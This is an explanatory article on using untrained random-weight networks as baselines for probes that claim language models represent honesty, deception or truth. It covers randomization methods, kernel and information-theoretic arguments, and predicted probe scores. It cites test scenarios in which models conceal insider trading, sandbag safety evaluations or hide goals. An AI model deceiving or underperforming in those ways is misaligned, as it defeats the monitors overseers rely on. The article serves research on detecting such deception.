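# Untrained network baselines for claims that language models represent deception or honesty

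## What a probe shows and what an untrained model is

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. AI safety researchers train probes to separate true statements from false ones, or honest answers from deceptive ones, and often take a high score as evidence that the model represents truth, honesty or deception. An untrained baseline checks that inference. The researcher gives the same texts to a network with the same architecture and tokenizer but random weights, trains the same kind of probe on its activations and compares the two scores.

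Suppose a probe separates honest from deceptive text with an AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The baseline is the score a probe gets on the same examples when it reads an untrained network with random weights. If the baseline is 0.90, most of the result comes from the texts and the architecture. If it is 0.50, the original probe depends on something that training produced, though not necessarily a representation of deception.

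### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table of embeddings. Training sets the values in this table along with all the model's other weights. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the token's existing vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and write $h_{i,\ell}$ for its value at token $i$ after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

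Training a probe requires choosing a layer and a token position, and the choice affects what the probe can detect. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took activations at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. When they used the statement's last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

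### How a probe produces a score

The most common probe is linear. In its usual form, as Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe it, it is a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer and one token:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a vector of the same length, $b$ is a single number, and $y$ is the label, such as 1 for a deceptive response. The product $w^\top h$ measures how far the activation lies along the direction $w$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Training the probe adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit labeled examples, usually with a penalty on large values of $w$, and leaves the language model's weights fixed.

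Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler alternative, the mass-mean probe, which needs no optimization. It takes the average activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, subtracts the average activation of the false ones, $\mu^-$, and uses the difference as its direction:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(h) = \sigma(\theta^\top h)$$

For test statements from the same distribution as the training statements, they use $\sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h)$ instead, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their class averages. They wanted to avoid a weakness of logistic regression. If the statements also vary along another direction that is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression tilts its boundary to reduce the interference, so $w$ no longer points along the truth direction.

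Neither formula depends on where the activations came from, so researchers can apply both probes to a random network as well as a trained one. Both can also fit noise. When the activations have more dimensions than the dataset has examples, some linear probe will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Researchers therefore score probes on examples that weren't used in training.

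Held-out examples from the same dataset can still be an easy test, because a wording pattern that runs through the whole dataset helps a probe as much on those examples as on the training examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the remaining 20%. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

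AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. If three deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, then eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is about 0.89. A value of 0 means that the probe ranks every pair backwards. AUROC involves no decision threshold, but a working monitor needs one, so papers often also report the share of deceptive responses the probe catches when the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of harmless text.

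### A running example

Much of the later work on deception probes builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They built several probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. The probes differ mainly in their training data.

Their main training set consists of instruction pairs. Each example presents a simple factual statement as the model's response to one of two prompts. One prompt starts "Pretend you are an honest person", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The probe learns to predict which prompt came before the statement, which is the same in both cases. Training leaves out the last five tokens of the response so that, as Natarajan and colleagues explain, the probe doesn't see the words that determine whether the statement is true.

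*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes two more probes from the same paper. One is trained on short role-play scenarios in which a character has an incentive to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The other uses a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", and takes the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" as its direction.

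In one of the tests, the model plays a trading agent that conceals insider trading; in another, it deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the instruction-pair probe. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a reproduction of that probe at layer 22 of the same model, with a threshold set on 1,000 samples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. On a role-play test set, the reproduced probe reached an AUROC of 0.963 and detected 86.7% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate, which matched the original figures.

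Two parts of this design serve as controls. Dropping the last five tokens keeps the truth of the statement out of the training data, and the Alpaca threshold limits false alarms on ordinary chat. Both leave the model's weights unchanged, so they don't show how the same probe would score on a random network.

That number would be useful because the label in the instruction pairs coincides exactly with one word in the prompt, so a probe that detects traces of that word will fit the training set. Von Klinski and colleagues found a sign of this when choosing a layer for each probe. They took the earliest layer with the best validation score, which was near the middle of the model for most probes but was layer 4, close to the input, for the instruction-pair probe. Apparently, the training label is as easy to decode at layer 4 as at any later layer. They moved to layer 22 only by selecting on a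 separate role-play dataset, which they describe as consistent with the original paper's procedure.

A shortcut through one prompt word would not by itself explain high scores on insider trading, but it suggests that the prompt's wording may contribute more than the headline figure implies. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the probe on answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther. Its AUROC was 0.862 when each answer appeared under its own system prompt, and 0.438 when true and false answers shared the same one.

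### Four claims that rest on one score

Papers can cite a probe score like 0.96 to support four claims: that the label can be decoded from the activations, that the model computed the label, that the model uses it, and that the label really corresponds to deception. Each claim needs different evidence, and an untrained baseline bears mainly on the claim about computation.

A probe directly measures whether a label can be decoded from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, treats high probe accuracy as evidence that the activations contain the information, and describes this finding as coarse-grained and correlational. It is also a weak claim about the model, because once the weights are fixed, the activations depend only on the input. In many deception datasets, the label can be determined from the transcript,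 for example when the response contradicts a tool result. Hollinsworth and colleagues call these contextual falsehoods. A good enough classifier could recover such labels from the raw text alone.

They contrast these with introspective falsehoods, whose labels depend on the model. If two models deny having a hidden goal in the same words, the denial is false only for the model that has one. The label therefore can't be determined from the text, or from the activations of a single random network, which are identical for identical transcripts.

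The model *computed* the label if its trained layers combined parts of the input into something a linear probe can read. Jayabahu's experiments show how easily decodability can be mistaken for computation. In his game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards, answered every rival falsely in the evaluation. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials still recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. But the prompt contains the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input, as Jayabahu points out. In a version of the task where the model had to infer the bit, the same kind of probe stayed at chance through layer 16.

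*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical practice in the field, classes the inference from "linearly decodable" to "computed by the network" as a mismatch between what was measured and what is claimed. An untrained baseline is most useful for checking this inference. A fully random network has no learned computation, so whatever a probe extracts from it must come from the input and the architecture. If the trained model scores no higher, the score does not support the claim that training produced the relevant structure. The label is still decodable, and the trained model may still have a representation of deception that this test did not require.

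Decoding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a clear example from image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately decoded the count from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

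Intervening on a model's activations can provide evidence that the model uses the information a probe finds. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt ending with the claim that Toronto is in Canada, copied single activations into a run where the claim was about Chicago, and measured how far the model's preference moved between "TRUE" and "FALSE". An untrained baseline cannot replace this experiment, because a random network gives no sensible answers for the intervention to change.

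Whether a label marks *deception* depends on what the examples contain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematic attempts to create a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. This definition excludes honest mistakes and conditioned responses, such as those of a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice.

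Role-play is harder to classify. In the insider trading test, the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot called Alpha. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a false report in that setting is an attempt to deceive or a performance of the assigned role. If it is a performance, an AUROC of 0.99 on the test is little evidence about the cases that worry safety researchers most.

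Some researchers study something narrower. Hollinsworth and colleagues set intent aside and train their probes to detect knowing falsehoods (statements that the model believes to be false). Marks and Tegmark restrict themselves to the factual truth of simple statements, but even that is hard to isolate. In their statements about the locations of cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, so a probe trained on those statements alone could be measuring how likely the text is. In the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), the correlation was −0.63, which is one reason they trained on both.

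Jayabahu's game produces the same ambiguity. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer that the task prescribes are always identical, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be tracking either one. When applied to rival trials at the final layer of the reward-trained Gemma model, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer should also score this low, so the score alone doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth.

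Deception probes can also respond to text that merely involves deception or invention. Natarajan and colleagues note that instruction-pair probes often flag fiction and role-play, and sometimes flag completely honest responses. An untrained baseline does little to resolve this, because training also teaches a model about fiction, personas and instructions. A probe that tracks any of these could score much higher on the trained model than on the untrained one.

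### Ways to make an untrained model

"Random weights" can mean several things. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares a number of versions. It tests sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many candidate features, but the same choices arise for probes. The table lists the paper's variants and adds fresh initialization and permutation.

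| Method | Weights in the network | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialization | New random values throughout, drawn as at the start of training | Everything learned, including the scale that weights reach in training |
| Step-0 checkpoint | The developer's saved weights from before the first training step | Every change that training made to that particular network |
| Scale-matched randomization | Random values with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Learned structure, but not the typical size of the weights |
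| Permutation of trained weights | The trained values of each matrix in shuffled order | The arrangement of the values, but not the values themselves |
| Embedding-preserving randomization | Trained token vectors with random layers | What the layers learned, but not what the token vectors learned |

The step-0 checkpoint is the most literal untrained model, but it is available only if the developer has released it, as the developers of the Pythia models used by Heap and colleagues did. Permuting the trained weights requires only the trained model and, unlike scale-matched noise, preserves any unusually large weights.

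On several of Heap and colleagues' measures, the scale-matched networks resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 checkpoint did. They suspect this is because the size of the weights can differ greatly before and after training. Weight size might also affect a probe, because the residual stream is the sum of the original embeddings and the layers' outputs. If random layers add only small vectors, the embeddings stay almost intact through the last layer. If they add large ones, random mixtures obscure the embeddings. Readers therefore need to know the scale of the weights when a paper reports a random-weight result.

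The treatment of embeddings may matter even more for deception. Trained token vectors reflect how people use words, so the vectors for "deceptive" and "lie" are related before any layer acts on them. If a network keeps these vectors, a probe trained on one word could work on the other even when the layers are random. Full randomization makes the two vectors unrelated, so a probe can benefit only from tokens that recur. Researchers should therefore keep the trained embeddings to measure what the layers contribute, and randomize them as well to measure what training as a whole contributes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting which kind of randomization a study used, for the same reason. It also lists a more local option, randomizing a single block of the network and leaving the rest trained.

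Random networks also differ from one another. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), a transformer has systematic preferences among tokens before training, and these depend on the random seed. These preferences are distinctive enough to tell apart two models trained the same way from different seeds. A baseline should therefore average over several random networks.

Two other controls resemble the untrained model, but neither shows what the text and the architecture contribute to a real score. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with each token's vector replaced by fresh random noise at every occurrence, which destroys the text but keeps the weights. The shuffled-label control keeps both the text and the weights and assigns the labels at random, which tests whether the probe and its evaluation produce high scores even when the labels carry no information.

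For the Goldowsky-Dill probe, a fair baseline would repeat the whole procedure on a randomized Llama-3.3-70B. It would train a probe on the instruction pairs, set the threshold from the random network's own scores on Alpaca, and test on insider trading and the other scenarios. It should also search for the random network's best layer. Layer 22 worked well for the trained model, but the most useful layer in a random network may be much closer to the input, so testing only layer 22 could make the baseline look weaker than it is.

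## What an untrained transformer passes on from its input

Running an untrained baseline on a 70-billion-parameter model takes a lot of computing, but the architecture alone is enough to roughly predict the result. A random transformer preserves which tokens a text contains and mixes them in a fairly simple way, but its weights hold no information about what the words mean. A probe's score on it should therefore depend mostly on whether the words in the text are enough to predict the label.

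### Token identity survives

Before training, each token's embedding is a list of independent random numbers. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors averages zero and typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For $d = 4{,}096$ that is 0.016, and even the most similar pair in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a cosine of only about 0.09. Each token's embedding is therefore nearly at right angles to all the others, so a probe can detect the token by pointing $w$ in the direction of its embedding.

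The residual stream carries the input embeddings through the network, so they are still part of the sum at the last layer. Training can erode this information, since it pushes each position's vector toward predicting the next token. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, a 2019 study of how token identity and position change across layers, cites Zhang and Bowman's 2018 finding that untrained LSTMs, an older type of network, beat trained ones at predicting token identity.

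In theory, the last token's activation preserves the entire prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives any two different prompts different activations at the last token. Their proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing a network that separates the prompts. The embeddings are enough if the prompts differ in the last token, and otherwise an attention head can copy the first differing token to the end. Random weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same activation.

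The theorem requires smooth activation functions, and it can fail when the weights or activations are rounded. It also doesn't establish how far apart two activations are, and a probe needs differences large enough to stand out from the other ways texts vary.

Untrained transformers can produce similar activations for unrelated inputs. *Transformers Are Born Biased* measured the similarity between last-token activations for different random inputs in an untrained 12-layer network built like GPT-2. The average cosine similarity was 0.46, compared with almost exactly zero when the network had only attention layers. The feed-forward layers cause this similarity because their activation function passes positive values more strongly than negative ones, which pushes every input partly in the same direction. Attention then amplifies the shared part.

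This is mostly harmless for a linear probe, because a component that is the same for every text adds a constant to $w^\top h$, which the bias term $b$ can cancel. If the remaining parts of the activations are unrelated to each other, a cosine of 0.46 leaves 54% of the squared length free to vary with the input. Contraction may also be much weaker in the Llama-style models common in deception research. It makes a random network predict the same few tokens repeatedly. In small GPT-2-style networks, the most frequently predicted token made up between 2.6% and 6.75% of predictions, but in LLaMA-2-style networks of the same size it never exceeded 0.09%.

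### Attention turns a text into a word count

A trained attention head gives some earlier tokens much more weight than others. A random one has no basis for choosing. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, worked out the details for a random network with GPT-2's dimensions. The scores that determine the attention weights have a variance of only about 0.008, so the weights come out almost equal. The first layer's output at position $i$ is then approximately an average:

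$$o_i \approx \frac{1}{i}\,M\sum_{j=1}^{i} \tilde e_j$$

Here $\tilde e_j$ is the normalized embedding of token $j$ and $M$ is a random matrix. Adding the token's own embedding gives the residual stream after the attention step, $e_i + o_i$. The sum in $o_i$ depends on how often each token has occurred but not on the order, so the activation contains the current token plus an approximate count of each token in the text so far.

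Except near the start of the text, the current token contributes more to the vector at its position than any single earlier token does. In Chi and colleagues' setup, each entry of an embedding has a variance of 0.0004, while one earlier token adds a variance of about $0.094/i^2$ to each entry of the average at position $i$. At position 100, the current token's vector is therefore about 6.5 times as long as the contribution of any single earlier token. This is one reason the choice of token position affects an untrained baseline. If a probe reads the vector at a final punctuation mark, the largest contribution comes from the mark itself and is the same for every statement, so the main thing that varies is the word count.

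Deeper layers change the count. The second layer averages vectors that already contain averages, and the earliest tokens appear in more of them. Under equal attention, a token at position $k$ reaches position $i$ along this two-step route with a weight of

$$\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=k}^{i}\frac{1}{j}$$

For a word at position 5 read from position 100, this weight is 0.031, about three times the 0.01 it would have in a single average. For a word at position 50, it is 0.007. A word in an instruction at the very start of a prompt, such as the request to be honest or deceptive, therefore leaves a larger trace than the same word would in the middle.

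The averages also contain information about position. Chi and colleagues show that the variance of $o_i$ shrinks in proportion to $1/i$, because later positions average over more vectors. They removed position embeddings from a random network, fed it random vectors, and trained a small nonlinear probe to predict each vector's position in a sequence of 512. Always guessing the middle gives an average error of 128 positions. The probe's error was lower, and it fell further as the number of layers increased.

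A linear probe can't measure variance directly, but it can get the same information in other ways. GPT-2 adds a different vector to the embedding at each position, and a linear probe can read position from these vectors even when they are random. Many newer models lack such vectors but begin every text with the same special token. That token's contribution to the average shrinks as $1/i$ along a fixed direction, so a probe can use it to estimate length. If deceptive responses in a dataset are longer than honest ones, a probe on an untrained model can use length to help tell them apart. Length and position also matter when researchers compare untrained GPT-2 with brain recordings.

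### How the tokenizer matters

Vocabulary size has little effect on how distinct the token vectors are. Going from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 raises the largest cosine expected between any two vectors in 4,096 dimensions only from about 0.09 to 0.10. How the tokenizer splits words matters more. A large vocabulary is more likely to have a single token for a country's name. If that name doesn't occur in the probe's training data, its random vector gives the probe no useful information. A small vocabulary is more likely to split the name into pieces, some of which recur in other names. If "Uzbekistan" and "Kazakhstan" end in the same token, a score that the probe learned for one carries over partly to the other.

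Splitting a word into several tokens can also leak a label through length. If "honest" is one token and its replacement is two, every later token in the second prompt moves one place to the right, so a probe could use position as well as the word itself.

There is little direct evidence on vocabulary size. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for 175 concepts, such as animals and emotions, in single dimensions of the residual stream. They scored each concept by how well the sign of the best dimension separated the concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. Untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B averaged 0.608 and 0.603, and untrained Mistral 7B averaged 0.679. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84. Nalagatla and colleagues attribute the untrained models' scores above 0.5 to similarity between embeddings that passes through the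 random layers, and Mistral's higher score to its smaller vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Chance may explain much of this. The best of several thousand random dimensions will separate any small set of tokens fairly well. By the study's estimate, random sets of 50 tokens reach about 0.63 to 0.65 in the trained models. The Qwen and Gemma scores are below that range. Mistral's is slightly above it, but its smaller vocabulary contains fewer of the concept words as single tokens, and chance scores rise when there are fewer tokens to separate.

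### Why training accuracy means nothing

If every text has its own activation vector, a probe with enough dimensions can memorize the labels. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover calculated when this is possible. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and divide them into two classes in every possible way. The number of divisions that a flat boundary through the origin can produce is

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

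The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that every set of $d$ or fewer points is linearly independent. There are $2^N$ possible divisions, so the separable share, $C(N,d)/2^N$, equals the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin.

With 2,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the share is exactly 1, because 1,999 tosses can never give 4,096 heads. Each of the $2^{2000}$ ways to label the examples has a linear probe that gets every label right, whether the labels record deception, the parity of the word count or coin flips. The share remains 1 up to 4,096 examples and falls to one half at 8,192. At 10,000 it is practically zero, because 9,999 tosses give about 5,000 heads with a standard deviation of 50. Adding a constant term $b$ to the probe is equivalent to adding one dimension.

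Perfect training accuracy on 2,000 examples is therefore no evidence about the model or the labels. If the labels came from coin flips, the same probe would get about 50% of 400 new examples right, give or take 2.5 percentage points. An untrained network can have the same 4,096 dimensions as a trained one, so comparing the two requires held-out examples.

### A probe on a random network is a kernel method

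What a random network allows a probe to generalize follows from the theory of random features. When training penalizes large values of $w$, the best $w$ is always a weighted sum of the training activations, $w = \sum_n \alpha_n h(x_n)$. The probe's score for a new text $x$, apart from the constant $b$, is then

$$w^\top h(x) = \sum_n \alpha_n\, k(x_n, x), \qquad k(x,x') = h(x)^\top h(x')$$

The function $k$, called a kernel, measures how similar two texts are in the network's activations. The probe depends on the network only through $k$, adding up the influence of its training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new text.

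In a wide random network, $k$ hardly depends on the particular weights. It is a sum over thousands of dimensions, so chance differences average out, and the architecture and how large the weights are determine what remains. *Infinite attention* (2020) derives such kernels for attention networks of infinite width, with a rule for each type of layer that computes its kernel from the previous layer's.

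The rule is simple for a random layer followed by ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. If two inputs are separated by an angle $\theta$, the cosine between their outputs is

$$\frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

Inputs at right angles come out with a cosine of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. *Transformers Are Born Biased* proves the same value for a single layer. An input cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.61, and identical inputs stay at 1. All texts become more alike, but the ranking of pairs by similarity doesn't change, so the pairs that share the most words are still the most similar. A probe on such a network therefore labels a text according to which training texts it shares words with.

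Training changes the kernel. In a model that has learned geography, "Paris is in France" can become more similar to "Tokyo is in Japan" than to "Paris is in Japan", even though it shares more words with "Paris is in Japan". Changes like this can let a trained model beat its untrained baseline.

Random layers can still do more than pass words along. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) froze a transformer's random layers and trained only its embedding layers. The resulting models could do some tasks, and as language models they produced text that was grammatical but largely nonsensical. The method worked best when the computation needed only a few dimensions. Training the embeddings encoded the inputs in a way that the random layers could use. Embedding-preserving randomization doesn't have this advantage, because its token vectors were trained to work with different layers.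 If the embeddings are trained further on top of the random layers, the baseline is no longer untrained.

### Activations cannot add information about the label

A result from information theory limits all of these networks, trained or not. The mutual information $I(T;S)$ measures how much knowing a text $S$ reduces uncertainty about its label $T$. According to the data-processing inequality, applying a function $f$ to the text cannot increase it:

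$$I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S)$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to the language model BERT. BERT's activations are a function of the sentence, so they can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, they can't contain less either, because one could recover the sentence from them. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this condition holds, and the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues supports it for random and trained transformers of the type used in current language models.

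Taken literally, this means that a trained network, an untrained one and the raw text all contain the same information about whether a statement is true, so a perfect probe would score equally well on each. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers can learn about language from such a probe but not about the network, and recommended studying how easy the information is to extract.

The inequality applies when the same function processes every text. If a dataset combines activations from two models, only one of which has a hidden goal, the activations can reveal which model produced them even when the transcripts are identical. In that case, the activations contain information about the label that the text lacks.

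Real probes are far from perfect. In the same study, the uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits before probing. A deep probe reduced it to 0.64 bits given only the word's identity, 0.39 bits with fastText word vectors, and 0.23 bits with BERT's activations. In Basque, Finnish, Turkish and several other languages, however, the probe did slightly better with fastText than with BERT. A perfect probe would do at least as well with BERT, since the word, and therefore its fastText vector, can be worked out from BERT's activations. The researchers attribute the gap to limited training data.

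Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the theory to account for the amount of data. In their version, processing can help because an observer who has seen few examples may extract more from a processed text than from the original. Processing can also hurt. With very little data, their probes overfit to BERT's activations, and ignoring the activations gave better predictions. Comparisons of untrained and trained networks should therefore use the same number of examples, and the result may differ at another dataset size.

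Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the observer instead of the data. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is the lowest average prediction error, measured as negative log probability, that the family can reach without seeing $X$, and the second is the lowest it can reach with $X$. Their example is an encrypted message. It contains as much information as the plain text in the ordinary sense, but a normal reader can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information. In these terms, a higher score on the trained model than on the untrained one means training has made information about the label more usable for a linear probe.

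The original inequality still sets a ceiling on probe scores. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) estimates the best score any predictor could reach from the full input and compares probes with it. When the task is to classify simple factual statements as true or false, the ceiling is close to perfect because the statement determines the label. Reaching it takes knowledge of the world, which only a trained network has in its weights.

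### Truth as an XOR pattern

Four statements about where cities are located show how a label can depend entirely on a text's words and still be out of reach for a word count:

| | is in France | is in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| **Paris** | true | false |
| **Tokyo** | false | true |

Suppose that a probe gives each word a score and adds the scores up. This is all a linear probe can do with an averaged word count, whatever the number of dimensions. Each city and each country appears once in the true statements and once in the false ones, so the two totals are always equal:

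$$s(\text{Paris, France}) + s(\text{Tokyo, Japan}) = s(\text{Paris, Japan}) + s(\text{Tokyo, France})$$

The true statements can't both score above zero while both false ones score below it. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR). Cover's result guarantees that four points in 4,096 dimensions are separable only if they are in general position, and these four are not, because the equation makes them linearly dependent.

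The words completely determine the label, so they carry one bit of information about it. An additive probe can use none of it, because it can do no better than give every statement a probability of one half. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can have high total information about a label but little that a restricted predictor can use, if it encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form.

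Held-out tests can look even worse than chance. Fit the additive score to three of the statements, with +1 for true and −1 for false, and leave out "Tokyo is in France". The equation then fixes the prediction:

$$s(\text{Tokyo, France}) = 1 + 1 - (-1) = +3$$

The probe scores this false statement as more likely to be true than either of the true ones, because "Tokyo" and "France" appeared only in true statements during training. Leaving out any of the other three statements gives the same kind of error, so accuracy across all four tests is 0%. With three cities and three countries in the same arrangement, the least-squares fit predicts +0.5 for an omitted false statement, which is a smaller error but still has the wrong sign.

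A random nonlinear layer makes the pattern separable in principle, but it does not correct the error. If the four words have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the ReLU kernel above gives a similarity of 0.61 for statements with one word in common and 0.32 for those with none. An exact fit to the same three statements now predicts about +2.0 for "Tokyo is in France". This statement shares a word with each of the true statements and none with the false one, so a probe that relies on overlap still wrongly labels it true.

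Larger datasets can show a milder form of this. If each name appears equally often in true and false statements, removing a false statement from the training data leaves its words slightly more associated with truth. An AUROC of 0.40 on an untrained model may reflect this effect, and does not show that the network represents truth in reverse. Crediting a trained model that scores 0.90 with an improvement of 0.50 would also be misleading. Garg expresses probe scores relative to what simple inputs already predict, but does not use this scale when those inputs predict well below chance.

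Keeping the trained embeddings does not remove the XOR problem, since a linear probe on their average still adds up one score per word. It does allow scores to carry over between similar words. The length of the summed vectors might also indirectly provide information about the label. If training has made the vectors for "Paris" and "France" similar, their sum is longer than the sum for "Paris" and "Japan", and a random nonlinear layer could make that difference detectable by a linear probe.

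### When one word gives the label away

Instruction pairs are an easy case for a word count, since the two versions differ only in the word "honest" or "deceptive". If both words are single tokens, then under equal attention the first layer's activations at position $i$ differ by

$$\frac{1}{i}\,M(\tilde e_{\text{honest}} - \tilde e_{\text{deceptive}})$$

Every pair has the same difference at a given position, because everything else cancels. A mass-mean probe subtracts one class average from the other, so it finds exactly this direction.

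The other words in the text add noise along that direction. If token vectors have equal length and $M$ keeps them nearly perpendicular, the gap between the two classes at position $i$ in $d$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{2d/i}$ times the standard deviation of the noise. In 4,096 dimensions, the gap is 9 standard deviations at position 100, which gives an AUROC of practically 1. It falls to 2.9 at position 1,000 (AUROC 0.98) and 0.9 at position 10,000 (AUROC 0.74). This estimate leaves out the current token's own vector and the feed-forward layers, which add noise. It also leaves out the extra weight that deeper layers give to early words, which helps the probe.

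The same probe should do badly on transcripts that contain neither "honest" nor "deceptive", the two words it was trained on. In a fully random network, the direction that separates those words is unrelated to the vectors for "profit" or "insider". The probe's score then depends on accidental overlaps, and its AUROC should average about 0.5.

### What the theory predicts

These arguments lead to a prediction for different kinds of label. The prediction is derived from an idealized network with random embeddings and nearly equal attention, not from experiments.

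| Label | What determines it | Predicted AUROC on an untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest or deceptive instruction, same wording in training and test | One word in the prompt | Near 1 for short texts |
| Truth of city statements, with names that are new in the test | Knowledge of geography | 0.5 on average |
| Truth of city statements, with the same names balanced across both labels | Knowledge of geography | 0.5 or lower |
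| Whether a response repeats a tool's result correctly | Whether two tokens match | Above 0.5 for very short texts |
| Whether the model has a hidden goal, with identical transcripts | The model's weights | Exactly 0.5 |

The prediction for new names holds even if the network is nonlinear and attention is unequal. Suppose that "France" and "Japan" are single tokens and neither occurs in the probe's training data. Their embeddings are independent random draws, so a network with the two vectors swapped is just as likely as the original. Swapping them exchanges the scores of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", so across many random networks, each statement scores higher than the other equally often. This is true for any probe, however powerful, although a single random network may give a result somewhat above or below 0.5.

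The argument fails if the names in true and false statements differ in more than their vectors. For example, true statements might contain longer names, or names whose pieces also occur in the training data. The argument also fails with trained embeddings, because the vectors for "France" and "Japan" are then no longer interchangeable. If the baseline scores above chance on new names, one of these causes is probably responsible. An experiment that resets LLaMA's weights gives some indication of how truth probes behave in practice.

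Matching tokens are an intermediate case, detectable in short texts but hard to detect in long ones. The sum of ten different token vectors of length 1 has a squared length of about 10, or about 12 if one of the ten tokens occurs twice. In 4,096 dimensions, chance overlaps between vectors change this figure by only about 0.2, so the repetition is easy to distinguish. Normalization divides by the length, so a repetition shrinks the component that all the texts share, and a linear probe can detect the change. With 100 tokens, the repetition still adds 2, but chance overlaps add or subtract about 2.2, and repeated common words such as "the" add far more noise. An untrained network should therefore be of little help in checking a response against a tool result in realistic transcripts.

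## Untrained networks in studies of the brain

Neuroscientists also fit linear models to a network's activations, but to predict brain recordings instead of labels. In several of these studies, untrained networks did much better than chance, and some researchers concluded that the architecture itself resembles the brain. Later analyses of language models attributed most of this success to simple properties of the text, such as the length of a sentence and its position in a passage.

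### How an encoding model works

In a typical experiment, researchers record volunteers' brain activity while they read or listen to a text. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels. Electrocorticography (ECoG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the brain's surface. The researchers then give the same text to a language model and collect its activations.

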